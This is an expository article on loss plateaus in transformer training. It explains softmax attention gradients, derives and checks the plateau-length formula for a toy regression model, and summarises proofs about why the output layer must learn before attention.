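# Loss plateaus and staged convergence in transformer training: theory of when attention sharpens

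## What a loss plateau is and why attention can be slow to learn

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss, a measure of its error. The loss does not always fall steadily. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Its loss plateaued near one poor value for a hundred steps or more, then dropped rapidly to the optimum.

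A loss plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss barely falls. In transformers, the drop that ends the plateau often coincides with attention sharpening, when attention shifts from the whole input to a few tokens. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) argue that the timing matters in practice because abilities that appear abruptly are hard to predict, which they consider a safety problem as well as a nuisance for developers. In simplified models, mathematicians can calculate how long the plateau lasts using a small number of ideas.

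### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or other symbols. The number of tokens in one sequence is the context length, T. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and an attention layer blends these vectors. To do so it computes an attention score sₜ for each token t, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights:

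aₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_T))

The weights are positive and sum to one. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Equal scores give every token the weight 1/T, and this uniform attention is the usual state at the start of training. How far a gap in scores concentrates attention depends on the context length. A token whose score is 5 above all the others takes about 94% of the attention among 10 tokens, but only 13% among 1,000. (Readers who go to the original papers should watch the vocabulary: Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, use "attention score" for the number after the softmax.)

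This computation uses three trainable matrices. The query matrix acts on the vector at the position gathering information, and the key matrix acts on each token that position might gather from. A token's score is the inner product of the two resulting vectors, usually scaled by a fixed factor. The value matrix turns each token into a value vector vₜ, and the layer returns the attended average o = a₁v₁ + … + a_Tv_T. An output layer turns o into a prediction. Simplified models usually fold the value matrix into the output layer, because nothing comes between the two.

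### Going downhill

For a numerical target, the loss is typically half the squared error. For a choice among words, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts from each weight its slope times a small number η, called the step size or learning rate. As the step size approaches zero, the weights trace a smooth curve. Theorists call this limit gradient flow and prefer it because they can describe the curve with differential equations.

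Training stalls wherever all slopes are zero, which can happen far from the best solution. For example, the loss ½(1 − xy)² has two weights, x and y. Both slopes are zero at x = y = 0, where the loss is 0.5, but the loss is 0 at x = y = 1. The origin is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient there is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The slopes are small near the origin, and at x = y = 0.1 the loss is still 0.49. A run that starts closer to the saddle therefore takes longer to leave it.

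Transformers multiply weights together in this way, queries by keys and attention weights by values, so when the initial weights are small, training starts close to a saddle. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a one-layer model, the leading term driving the key and query matrices is zero when all weights are zero. Those matrices stay at their small initial size while the embedding and output weights grow.

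Papers usually state results about phase lengths in order notation. A time of O(T²) is at most some constant times T², a time of Ω(T²) is at least some constant times T², and a time of Θ(T²) is both. The constants can be large. Because O gives only an upper bound, O results for two phases do not establish which one lasts longer.

### The gradient for an attention score

How strongly does training push on a single score? School algebra is nearly enough to find out. Raise sₜ by a tiny amount h and leave the other scores alone. Then exp(sₜ) grows by a factor of about 1 + h. Token t supplies a share aₜ of the softmax's denominator, so the denominator grows by a factor of about 1 + aₜh. The weight aₜ therefore rises by about aₜ(1 − aₜ)h, and every other weight aᵣ falls by about aᵣaₜh. Putting these changes into the attended average moves it by h·aₜ(vₜ − o). If g is the gradient of the loss with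 respect to o, the slope for the score is

∂L/∂sₜ = aₜ g·(vₜ − o)

where the dot is an inner product. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same expression by the chain rule. Descent subtracts the slope, so a score rises when its value vector would reduce the loss more than the current average does, and falls when it would reduce the loss less.

The factor aₜ is about 1/T under uniform attention. In a context of a thousand tokens, the one useful token starts with a thousandth of the weight, and the gradient on its score is scaled down by the same factor. The bracket vₜ − o matters just as much, because if all value vectors are equal, each equals the average and every score has zero gradient, however large the error. Random initial values differ, but the useful token's value is as likely to lie on the wrong side of the average as on the right one.

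A three-token example shows the sizes involved. Let the values be plain numbers, the target 1 and the loss ½(o − 1)², so that g = o − 1. All scores start at zero, and only the first token is useful. If the output layer already assigns the values 1, 0 and 0, then o = 1/3 and g = −2/3. The slope for the first score is ⅓ × (−⅔) × (1 − ⅓) = −4/27, and for each of the other two it is +2/27. One step with η = 1 moves the weights from 0.33 each to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. Weaker values or a longer context shrink the slope:

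| Tokens | Value of the useful token (all others 0) | Error signal g | Slope for the useful token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.67 | −0.148 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.97 | −0.021 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 300 | 1 | −0.997 | −0.0033 |
| 300 | 0.1 | −0.9997 | −0.00033 |

The error is largest in the row where attention receives no signal at all.

Attention cannot shift until something else changes, and the output layer can change first. In the same derivation by Agarwal and colleagues, the gradient for a value vector is aₜg when a single position attends to it. This expression contains no difference that could cancel, so under uniform attention the gradient is small but not zero. Over many training sequences, the useful token's content correlates with the target while the content of the others averages out, and the output layer slowly learns the correlation. The bracketed term in the score gradient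 then moves away from zero, and attention starts to shift. More attention on the useful token leads to a larger update to its value, which in turn increases the gradient on its score. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the sharp drop after the plateau in their model to this feedback.

### Flat loss, unmoved attention and phases in proofs

The period before attention starts to change, the loss plateau, and the first phase of a proof often overlap, but any of them can occur without the other two.

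In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, the share of attention on the right positions rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150 while the loss hardly changed, so attention can change during a plateau. Plateaus can also occur in networks without attention. In *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Chen, Luo and Wang (2024) prove that an ordinary two-layer network with small initial weights goes through a plateau, a descent and a second plateau.

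Attention can also stay close to uniform while the loss falls to zero. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, found this when they simulated a one-layer model whose attention weights learned at a hundredth of the output layer's rate. The uninformative tokens in their data cancel on average, so a large enough output layer can amplify the diluted signal from the useful ones. This would have worked less well if the uninformative tokens had carried misleading content.

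Finally, a training phase is a stage of training defined for the purposes of a proof. Huang and colleagues start a new phase when a different quantity begins to dominate the change in attention, regardless of what the loss is doing. In the second phase of Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, attention is nearly constant but the loss falls at a rate of O(1/t), so the phase is not a plateau.

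*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two phases of training. In the first, attention barely changes, while the loss falls on some sequences and at first rises on others. By the end of this phase, the model classifies every training sequence correctly although the total loss is still large, so accuracy need not track loss or attention either. In the second phase, attention and the output layer both change, and the loss falls throughout.

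### From training time to steps

Gradient flow uses a continuous training time t instead of discrete steps. Each step of gradient descent advances that time by the step size η, so a phase of length t takes about t/η steps. Suppose a plateau lasts for 10 units of time and the descent after it for 40. With η = 0.01, they take 1,000 and 4,000 steps. Halving η to 0.005 doubles both counts, to 2,000 and 8,000, and leaves their ratio unchanged. A plateau length given in steps is therefore hard to interpret without the step size. The bound that Huang and colleagues prove for their two-phase case scales the same way, with a factor of 1/η in both terms.

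The conversion requires a step size that is the same for all weights and small enough for the steps to follow the smooth curve without overshooting. In the model of Vashisht and Ramaswamy, as long as attention is not yet saturated, the scale of the output layer grows like ln(1 + t), while the scale of the attention scores grows like r·(ln(1 + t))², where r is the attention step size divided by the output step size. Changing only one of the two step sizes therefore alters the course of training as well as its speed. The conversion also does not apply to optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update during training.

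### Three meanings of "data size"

Saying that a phase grows with the size of the data is ambiguous, because "size" can mean the number of training examples, the context length, or the number of distinct features or symbols. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, use separate letters for these, with P for the number of training prompts, N for the number of examples in each prompt, and D for the dimension of the inputs. Their model learns regression in context, meaning that it solves a new task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) also need the distinction in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, where a model learns to detect one symbol in a string.

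| Work | Training examples | Context length | Features, symbols or dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and Huang | P | N | D |
| Zucchet and colleagues | unlimited | T | d |
| Huang and colleagues (2023) | unlimited | N, at least a polynomial in K | K |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | unlimited, or of order d ln d | random, d − 1 on average | d |
| Yang and colleagues | n, at least of order L² up to logarithms | L | d, at least nL |

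A longer context lowers the starting weight 1/T. More symbols make each one rarer, so its weights receive fewer useful updates. More training examples do not by themselves speed up a step that averages over all of them, but they make that average more accurate.

In several of these set-ups, changing one size also changes another, as the table shows. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's task, for example, doubling the alphabet roughly doubles the average string length, so a formula in d alone mixes the effects of alphabet size and string length.

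### The usual simplifications

Nobody can yet solve the training equations of a full transformer, so theorists study simplified models whose equations they can solve. Most use a single layer, which leaves one set of attention weights to track.

Most theoretical analyses merge the key and query matrices into one. Predictions depend only on the product of the two, so the merged model can compute the same things with fewer interacting parts, but it learns differently. With separate matrices, the gradient for each contains the other as a factor, so when both are small, both change very slowly. Merging removes this source of delay. Vashisht and Ramaswamy find that separate matrices behave roughly like a merged one whose step size grows during training. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), which itself uses the merged form, reports that Zhang and colleagues found markedly different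 learning paths for merged and separate matrices in attention without softmax. A plateau length from a merged model may therefore not carry over to a model with separate matrices.

Some authors go further and freeze the value matrix. Huang and colleagues do this partly because theorists commonly fix the last layer to concentrate on the others, and partly because softmax already normalises the output. In their model, the values are the correct labels of the examples in the prompt, so they are informative from the first step and attention can learn without an output layer having to be learned first.

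Population loss is the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, as if data were unlimited. Using it removes the random variation of a particular sample, and symmetries in the data then reduce thousands of equations to a handful. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove their main result for the population loss, then extend it to a finite sample.

Tokens are orthogonal when the inner product of any two of their vectors is zero. Yang and colleagues compare them to one-hot codes, in which each word has its own coordinate. An update for one token then does not change the model's direct response to the others. Real vocabularies cannot be exactly orthogonal, because a space of a few thousand dimensions cannot hold 50,000 mutually orthogonal vectors.

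Bai and Huang make the most drastic simplification by dropping the softmax. They also merge the key and query matrices and fix the values, which makes the prediction linear in the trained weights and lets them solve for the whole training path exactly. But the training loss is then convex, with no saddle points. Under gradient flow, the decline of a convex loss never speeds up, so this model cannot show an opening plateau followed by a sudden drop. Yang and colleagues keep the softmax and train separate key, query and value matrices together with the output weights from random initial values, though still with one layer and orthogonal tokens.

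## Regression where only one token matters: a formula for the length of the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues designed a regression task simple enough that two equations describe the feedback between attention and the output layer. From these equations they derived how long the loss stays flat.

### The task and the model

Each input is a sequence of T tokens, and each token is a vector of d random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d. The target is y* = W*x_T, where x_T is the last token and W* is a fixed d × d matrix. To solve the task, a model has to attend only to the last token and reproduce W*.

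The model has two sets of trainable weights. The first is a list of attention scores a, one for each position. The second is a matrix W, the output layer, which multiplies the attended average to give the prediction. Scores belong to positions and do not depend on what the tokens contain, so the model has no query or key matrices. (In the paper's notation a stands for a score, and α is the attention weight on the last token.)

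Training follows gradient flow on the population loss, with all scores and all entries of W starting at zero. Symmetry then removes most of the variables. The T − 1 irrelevant scores receive identical gradients and stay equal, so the gap Δa between the last token's score and the others describes attention completely:

α = 1 / (1 + (T − 1)·exp(−Δa))

The matrix W, for its part, only ever moves along the direction of W*. If the columns of W* have length one, then W = wW*/√d for a single number w, and w = √d means that W equals W*. The loss becomes

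L = ½ [ (√d − αw)²/d + (1 − α)²w²/(d(T − 1)) ]

The first term is the error on the last token, whose strength in the prediction is αw but should be √d. The second is noise from the other tokens, which share the remaining attention.

At w = 0 the loss is 0.5. If attention stayed uniform, the best w would be √d, which would lower the loss by a fraction 1/T, from 0.5 to 0.499 when T = 512. A larger W would do worse, because it amplifies the noise more than the signal. Unlike in the simulation by Vashisht and Ramaswamy, the uninformative tokens do not cancel here, so almost all of the improvement can come only after attention sharpens.

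### Why the output layer moves first

Under gradient flow the two numbers change as follows:

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) · [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1)) ]

In the first equation, √d − αw is the part of the target still missing from the prediction. It is multiplied by α because only that share of the last token reaches W. The subtracted term pulls w down because a larger W lets through more noise.

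In the second equation, the factor α(1 − α), which also appears in the gradient for a single score, is close to zero when the last token gets almost none or almost all of the attention. The first term in the bracket is the benefit of passing more of the last token to W. The second is the benefit of taking attention away from the noisy tokens, so the noise helps move attention to the last token.

Both terms in the bracket contain w, so the slope for the score gap is zero at w = 0. The slope for w starts at 1/(√d·T), where 1/T is the initial attention weight and 1/√d is the product of the size of W*, √d, and the variance of each token coordinate, 1/d. Because this slope is small but not zero, the starting point is near a saddle point but is not one itself.

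### Deriving the escape time

Even two equations are too hard to solve exactly, so Zucchet and colleagues linearised them, keeping only the terms that matter close to the start. There α is about (1 + Δa)/T. With c = 1/(√d·T), the equations become

dw/dt = c(1 + Δa)

dΔa/dt = c·w

They also drop a term −w/(dT), which is smaller than the others by a factor of √d. The solution that starts from zero is

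w = sinh(ct), Δa = cosh(ct) − 1

where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 and cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Early on, w grows like ct and Δa like (ct)²/2. When ct = 0.1, for instance, w is 0.1 but Δa is only 0.005. By ct = 1 they have reached 1.18 and 0.54, and both then grow exponentially.

The same approximation turns the loss into ½ − cw(1 + Δa), which equals ½(1 − c·sinh(2ct)). The escape time is the moment when the loss has fallen by a fraction ε, so that c·sinh(2ct) = ε. For large x, sinh x is about eˣ/2, and solving for t gives

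t ≈ (√d·T/2) · ln(2ε√d·T)

The square root applies only to d. The paper's main text omits the 2 inside the logarithm, which changes the result by less than a tenth. For d = 64, T = 512 and ε = 0.8, the formula gives 2,048 × ln(3,277), or about 16,600 units of time, without the 2 and about 18,000 with it. Without the 2, doubling the context length T raises the result to about 36,000, while doubling the dimension d raises it to about 24,400.

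### How well the formula matches the simulations

Zucchet and colleagues also simulated the toy model for many values of d and T, and measured the time until the loss fell from 0.5 to 0.1, which corresponds to ε = 0.8. Their results fit the power law 1.51·T^0.99·d^0.49 (R² = 0.999). The exponents are close to the 1 and ½ in √d·T, but the times are much shorter. At d = 64 and T = 512, the power law gives about 5,600 units, a third of the formula's value.

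The logarithm in the formula also doesn't appear in the measurements. Doubling T from 512 to 1,024 should make the plateau 2.17 times as long according to the formula, but the fit gives 1.99 times.

Both discrepancies come from the linear approximation, which replaces exp(Δa) with 1 + Δa. At the calculated escape time, this approximation gives a score gap of about 40 and puts about 8% of the attention on the last token. In the real softmax, a gap of 6.2 already gives the last token half of the attention.

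Zucchet and colleagues stop at the linear version, but keeping the exponential takes only a few lines. While attention is still small, α is about exp(Δa)/T, so that

dw/dt = c·exp(Δa), dΔa/dt = c·w·exp(Δa)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dΔa/dw = w, hence Δa = w²/2, and the first becomes dw/dt = c·exp(w²/2). Its solution goes to infinity after a finite time, √(π/2)/c, or about 1.25·√d·T. At that point attention is no longer small and the approximation ends, but so does the plateau. This estimate contains no logarithm and comes within a tenth of the fitted values:

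| d | T | Linearised formula | Power law fitted to simulations | 1.25·√d·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 16,600 | 5,600 | 5,100 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 36,000 | 11,100 | 10,300 |
| 128 | 512 | 24,400 | 7,800 | 7,300 |

The improved approximation also shows how little attention and loss change before the drop. With d = 64 and T = 512, attention on the last token starts at 0.20% and is only 0.25% halfway through the plateau. Nine tenths of the way through, it is still below 1%, and the loss has fallen by about 0.3%.

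The two equations themselves remained accurate in an experiment that departed from their assumptions. Zucchet and colleagues drew W and W* at random instead of starting W at zero, and trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. With T = d = 256 and batches of 32, the loss, the attention weight and w stayed close to the theoretical curves.

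### After the drop

Once attention begins to concentrate, the output layer overshoots W*. If only half of the attention is on the last token, a matrix twice as large as W* compensates for the missing half, and the noise from the other 511 tokens is by then spread too thinly to matter much. As attention sharpens further, w falls back towards √d. Zucchet and colleagues show that w stays close to its best value for the current attention throughout this stage, while the loss keeps flattening in the direction of Δa. Late in training, attention therefore learns more slowly than the output layer.

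Attention can also keep sharpening when the task does not require it, so sharp attention at the end of training is weak evidence that only one token mattered. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a matrix multiplied by a softmax vector, as here, but with no random tokens and a fixed target that many attention patterns fit equally well. For a classification loss, they proved that attention converges to the single token whose value vector was most useful at the start of training. The convergence can be slow, since their bound on the other tokens' weights, relative to that token's weight, shrinks only like 1/ln t. They attribute the effect to training the values and the scores together.

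### Repetition shortens the plateau

Real text repeats itself, and Zucchet and colleagues added two kinds of repetition to their task. In their slides, they illustrate both with the name "Harry Potter", which appears several times in a single chapter and more often than "Sirius Black" across all the books.

Repetition within a context places B copies of the relevant token in each sequence, always at the same positions. Uniform attention then gives the relevant content a share of B/T from the start instead of 1/T. This strengthens the gradients for both the output layer and attention, and the plateau becomes proportional to √d·T/B. The fitted power law matches the simulations almost perfectly when T is replaced by T/B. Four copies would shorten the plateau in the example from 5,600 units to about 1,400. However, the toy model then fails on sequences without copies, because it has learned to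 spread its attention over all B positions.

Repetition across samples works less directly. With probability p, the relevant token is a vector that stays fixed throughout training, and otherwise it is random as before. This gives the data much more signal along the fixed vector. With d = 64 and p = 0.2, the relevant token's mean square is 0.21 in that direction and 0.0125 in any orthogonal direction. W quickly learns how to treat the repeated token, which is enough to give attention a useful gradient. Attention then sharpens, which speeds up learning in the remaining directions.

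Tracking the repeated direction separately requires a third equation. Linearising the larger system gives a plateau proportional to

√d·T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

This expression equals the earlier √d·T when p = 0 and falls to T when p = 1, because the model then has only one direction to learn. Between these extremes, repetition helps more when d is larger. Repeating a token in a fifth of the samples shortens the plateau to 56% of its length when d = 64, and to 30% when d = 256. The expression fits simulations at T = 4,096 well (R² = 0.992), even though Zucchet and colleagues measured the loss on data without repetition.

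The head start from repetition is temporary. Samples that use the repeated token contain no information about the other directions, so the model learns those more slowly and eventually falls behind one trained on varied data. Heavy repetition can also make larger models overfit. This happened to transformers trained on an associative-recall task in the same study, but not to the toy model, because its best solution is the same with and without repetition.

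### The same task in a transformer

The toy model omits most of a transformer's components, so Zucchet and colleagues repeated the experiment with an otherwise standard two-layer transformer from which they removed layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers. Each layer had four attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel), and they trained the model using Adam with a step size of 0.0001. The relevant token now appeared at a random position, and an extra input feature marked it, so attention had to depend on content.

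The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply. The number of steps on the plateau again followed a power law, 0.76·d^1.29·T^0.80·B^−0.80 (R² = 0.995). As before, higher dimensions (d) and longer contexts (T) lengthen the plateau, and more copies within the context (B) shorten it. The exponents of T and B still have the same size and opposite signs, as expected if only the share B/T matters.

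The exponents differ between the two models, so context length matters more than dimension in the toy model but less in the transformer. Doubling the context length multiplies the plateau's length by 1.99 in the toy model and by 1.74 in the transformer. Doubling the dimension multiplies it by 1.40 in the toy model and by 2.45 in the transformer. The toy formula would therefore greatly underestimate how much a transformer's plateau lengthens as the dimension grows.

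No power law fitted the transformer results for repetition across samples, partly because the loss curves after the drop had very different shapes for different values of p, which made measurement difficult. More repetition still shortened the plateau, especially in high dimensions.

To find out where the exponents come from, Zucchet and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

| Model and training | Exponent of d | Exponent of T |
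|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient descent | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, 2 layers and 4 heads, Adam | 1.29 | 0.80 |
| Transformer, 1 layer and 1 head, Adam | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Transformer, 1 layer and 1 head, SGD | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Transformer, relevant token at a fixed position, Adam | 1.21 to 1.22 | 0.29 to 0.30 |

Replacing Adam with SGD had the largest effect. It made the plateau up to nearly a hundred times longer on the hardest settings, although that factor depends partly on the two optimizers' step sizes, which the researchers tuned by hand. SGD also brought the exponent of T back to about 1, as in the toy model. A likely reason is that Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a gradient that is small only because the context is long causes less delay.

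The exponent of d does not return to ½ in any of these variants. Fixing the relevant position makes the task more like the toy version, but it moves the exponent of T further from 1. The toy model and the choice of optimiser together therefore plausibly explain the dependence on context length, but the strong dependence on dimension remains unexplained.

Later experiments support the role of context length but complicate the role of sparsity. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that longer contexts multiplied the plateau length in transformers trained on cellular automata. In a parity task, however, the hardest attention patterns covered about half of the tokens rather than a few.

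### When the informative token moves

Zucchet and colleagues adapted their task from single-location regression, which Marion, Biau and colleagues introduced in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024). In that task, the informative token can be anywhere in the input. Every token is a random vector. The informative token's mean points in a hidden direction k*, while the other tokens have mean zero. The target is the informative token's component along a second hidden direction, v*, plus noise. A model has to learn k* to find the informative token and v* to predict the target from it.

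Ordinary linear regression cannot do this. If the informative token is equally likely to be at any position, the best linear predictor gives every position the same weight, and in long sequences it does no better than always predicting zero.

The predictor that Marion and colleagues analyse has two trainable vectors, k and v, one for each hidden direction. They replaced the softmax with the error function erf, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, which allows exact formulas for the population loss. This also removes the competition between tokens, since each token's weight depends only on its own score, and the factor 1/T that slows attention in the softmax model disappears. The training algorithm rescales k and v to length one after every step, so the output layer cannot start at zero. However, a random v is almost perpendicular to v* in high dimensions, so the initial signal is still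 weak.

Marion and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a small enough step size recovers both hidden directions, up to a shared change of sign that does not affect the predictions. The proof assumes that training starts with k perpendicular to v*, v perpendicular to k*, and k and v perpendicular to each other. These conditions persist during training and reduce the problem to two numbers, the alignment of k with k* and that of v with v*, much as w and Δa suffice in the later model. Such a start cannot be chosen in practice because it depends on the unknown directions, but random starts in high dimensions come close to it. The theorem guarantees that training converges to these directions but does not give the length of any phase.

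Their simulations nevertheless agree with Zucchet and colleagues on the order of events. With 10 tokens of dimension 400 and random starting vectors, v aligned with v* much faster than k aligned with k*, so the output layer again learned before attention did. From these starts, k reliably aligned with k* only when the researchers gradually reduced the factor that multiplies the scores inside erf.

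Dohmatob (2025), in *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers*, analyzed the same task with the softmax included, and so covered the competition between tokens that Marion and colleagues had removed. The softmax makes every attention weight depend on all the scores, through a sum of exponentials of random numbers. Physicists had already studied such sums in the random energy model, a simplified description of disordered materials. Dohmatob used their methods to derive exact expressions for the population loss that depend only on the overlaps between the learned vectors and the ideal ones. He also described how gradient descent changes the overlaps, and proved that under broad conditions they converge to the ideal solution.

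Keeping the softmax affects the error a trained model can reach, as well as the course of its training. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) showed that on single-location regression with unlimited data, softmax attention can reach the lowest error possible for any predictor, whereas linear attention cannot. With limited training data, softmax attention also falls short of that optimum but still consistently outperforms linear attention.

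## Detecting a symbol in a string: why the output layer must move first

In single-location regression, the output layer learned before attention did, but attention might also have learned if it had gone first. To test whether the order matters, Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the output layer and attention of a one-layer transformer separately and in different orders. In their task, a single training step on attention helps only after the output layer has taken a step.

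### The task and the ideal solution

The alphabet has d symbols, and one of them, s, is the target. A string has the label +1 if it contains s and −1 if it does not. The learner is not told which symbol is the target. All symbols are equally likely at every position. After each symbol, the string ends with probability 1/(d − 1), so its length has no upper limit and exactly half of all strings are positive. With d = 50, the average length is 49, but one string in 49 is only one symbol long and about one in eight has more than 100 symbols.

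The order of the symbols does not matter, so the model ignores positions. It gives each symbol i a trainable attention score αᵢ and a trainable output weight βᵢ. (The paper calls the αᵢ "attention weights", and in the previous section α stood for the attention on the last token.) If symbol i occurs Cᵢ times, its total share of the attention is

γᵢ = Cᵢ exp(αᵢ) / (C₁ exp(α₁) + … + C_d exp(α_d))

and the prediction is f = β₁γ₁ + … + β_dγ_d − 1. The loss is half the squared difference between f and the label.

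Ideally, β_s is 2 and all other output weights are 0, so that f = 2γ_s − 1. The output is then exactly −1 for any string without s, however attention is distributed, but it is close to +1 for a string with s only if s receives nearly all the attention. Under uniform attention, a single s among 49 symbols gives −0.96, almost the same output as for a string without s. The loss is guaranteed to be at most ε once the score of s exceeds every other score by ln(4d/ε²), which is 14.5 for d = 50 and ε = 0.01.

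### Why training one part is not enough

Han and Ghoshdastidar prove their impossibility results by comparing a negative string with the positive strings obtained by inserting s into it. The strings are nearly identical, but their correct predictions differ by 2. If the model's outputs cannot differ by that much, it makes a large error on either the negative string or the positive ones. For long enough strings, the positive strings are together at least half as likely as the negative one, so these errors cannot be confined to rare cases.

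Suppose only attention is trained and the output weights are fixed without knowledge of s. The proof takes s to be the symbol with the smallest output weight. Each prediction is a weighted average of the output weights of the symbols in the string, minus 1. If the smallest weight is at least 1, every prediction is at least 0, which is wrong for all negative strings. If the smallest weight is below 1, each negative string leads to an error in one of two ways. If its average is at least 1, its own prediction is wrong. If its average is below 1, inserting s keeps the average below 1, so the predictions for the resulting positive strings are wrong. The loss therefore stays above 1/32 for any choice of attention scores.

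If only the output layer can learn, the proof takes the symbol with the lowest attention score, s, as the target. In a long string, a single s then gets at most an equal share of the attention, so β_s must be roughly as large as the string's length to compensate. But for strings that contain only s, the prediction is β_s − 1. With d = 50, only one string in 2,402 is like this, yet at β_s = 51 these strings alone would add about 0.5 to the loss. The proof shows that the loss is at least 1/864 for any β_s.

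More heads can make up for frozen attention. With d heads, each attending to a different symbol, the output layer only has to pick the right head. But about √d heads are too few, whatever their scores. In any string, the squares of one head's attention shares add up to at most 1, so the total over H heads is at most H. At least one of the d symbols therefore has an average total of H/d or less, and inserting that symbol changes the prediction very little unless the output weights are large. This is why the theorem requires the norm of the output weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) to be at most d^¼. Han and Ghoshdastidar do not know whether this condition is necessary, but the solutions they know of have a norm of 2 or less.

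The constant in front of √d is small, so this result concerns very large alphabets. The proof works when H times the squared norm is below about 0.015d. For d = 50 this limit is 0.75, but a single head with the ideal output weight of 2 already gives 4. By contrast, *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (2023) proves that a layer with many random, frozen heads and trained value matrices can represent a broad class of functions that ignore token order.

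Freezing the query and key matrices also has a different effect in a multi-layer transformer, where attention can still change because training alters the vectors those matrices act on. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained multi-layer transformers with some parts frozen at their random initial values. On a task of retrieving one of up to 30 stored values, a model with frozen query and key matrices reached 97% accuracy, against 100% for the full model. When they instead made the attention weights random constants that do not depend on the input, accuracy fell to 11%. Constant attention matches the theorem more closely, though it did not hurt performance on some other tasks, such as adding ten-digit numbers. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that methods which fine-tune only the attention or only the output layer may have fundamental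 limits. The 97% result is a reason to test that suggestion on deep models before applying it to them.

### Why one attention step cannot come first

Theorists often simplify the training of ordinary two-layer networks to one gradient step on the first layer followed by full training of the output layer, which provably works for some tasks. The equivalent here is one attention step followed by output training. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that this fails for at least one target when attention starts out uniform and d ≥ 9, for any initial output weights and any step size.

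Whichever symbol in a string is the target, the label is +1 and the error is the same. The difference between the symbol's output weight and the attention-weighted average varies, but these differences, weighted by attention, sum to zero. Averaged over all strings, the slope for the target's own score therefore sums to zero over the d possible targets. At least one target must have a slope of zero or more, so the step lowers its score or leaves it unchanged. That target's share of the attention stays below 4/d in many long strings, and the output layer again has to compensate with a weight that is far too large for short ones.

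In this case, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least 1/6,912. Like the 1/864 bound for output-only training, this rules out perfect learning but not a loss of, say, 0.01. The loss in the experiments was much larger. With 50 symbols, both training plans ended at about 0.36 in the theorem's units, compared with 0.5 for a model that always predicts 0.

### One output step, one attention step, then output training

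The successful plan starts with all scores and output weights at zero and has three phases. For d = 50, ε = 0.01 and a first step size η₁ = 10, the theorem requires the following:

| Phase | Condition in the theorem | Value in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output step | 0 < η₁ < (d − 1)/2 | 10 (the limit is 24.5) | β_s = 0.40, all others 0.20 |
| One attention step | η₂ > 20(d − 1)² ln(8d/ε)/η₁ | above about 50,900 | score of s leads by at least 10.6 |
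| Output training with step size 1 | at least 4d ln(16d/ε) steps | about 2,260 steps | β_s near 2, all others near 0 |

At the start, the model predicts −1 for every string, so only positive strings produce an error. The target symbol makes up 2/d of those strings on average, and every other symbol about half as much. The first step therefore raises β_s about twice as much as the other output weights, so they differ by η₁/(d − 1), or 0.20.

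That difference gives attention its signal. The slope for the target's score is

∂L/∂α_s = (β_s − βⱼ) · E[(f − y)γ_s(1 − γ_s)]

where βⱼ is the common weight of the other symbols, y is the label and E is the average over all strings. With equal output weights the slope would be zero. The upper limit on η₁ keeps all output weights below 1, so that predictions for positive strings are still too low and more attention to s still reduces the loss. One very large step then puts nearly all the attention on s. With attention fixed in the right place, the loss is a convex function of the output weights, and ordinary gradient descent finishes the job.

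The step sizes and step counts in the table are sufficient, but much larger than necessary. For instance, the proof replaces a factor of about 0.90 with 1/20. Without such simplifications, an η₂ of about 1,600 gives the same lead of 10.6. The last phase needs only about five steps instead of 2,260, because the error in β_s halves at each step and the other output weights contribute less than 0.01 to the loss from the start. Those weights shrink by only about 1% per step, so reducing the loss to 0.0001 would take about 220 steps.

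Oymak, Rawat and colleagues had already used this order in *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023). They also started from zero, then took one step on the output layer, one on attention and another on the output layer. Their inputs had fixed length, and a constant fraction of the tokens was relevant. They noted that too large a first output step can turn attention away from the relevant tokens. Han and Ghoshdastidar extend the plan to strings of unbounded length and prove that the simpler plans fail on the same task.

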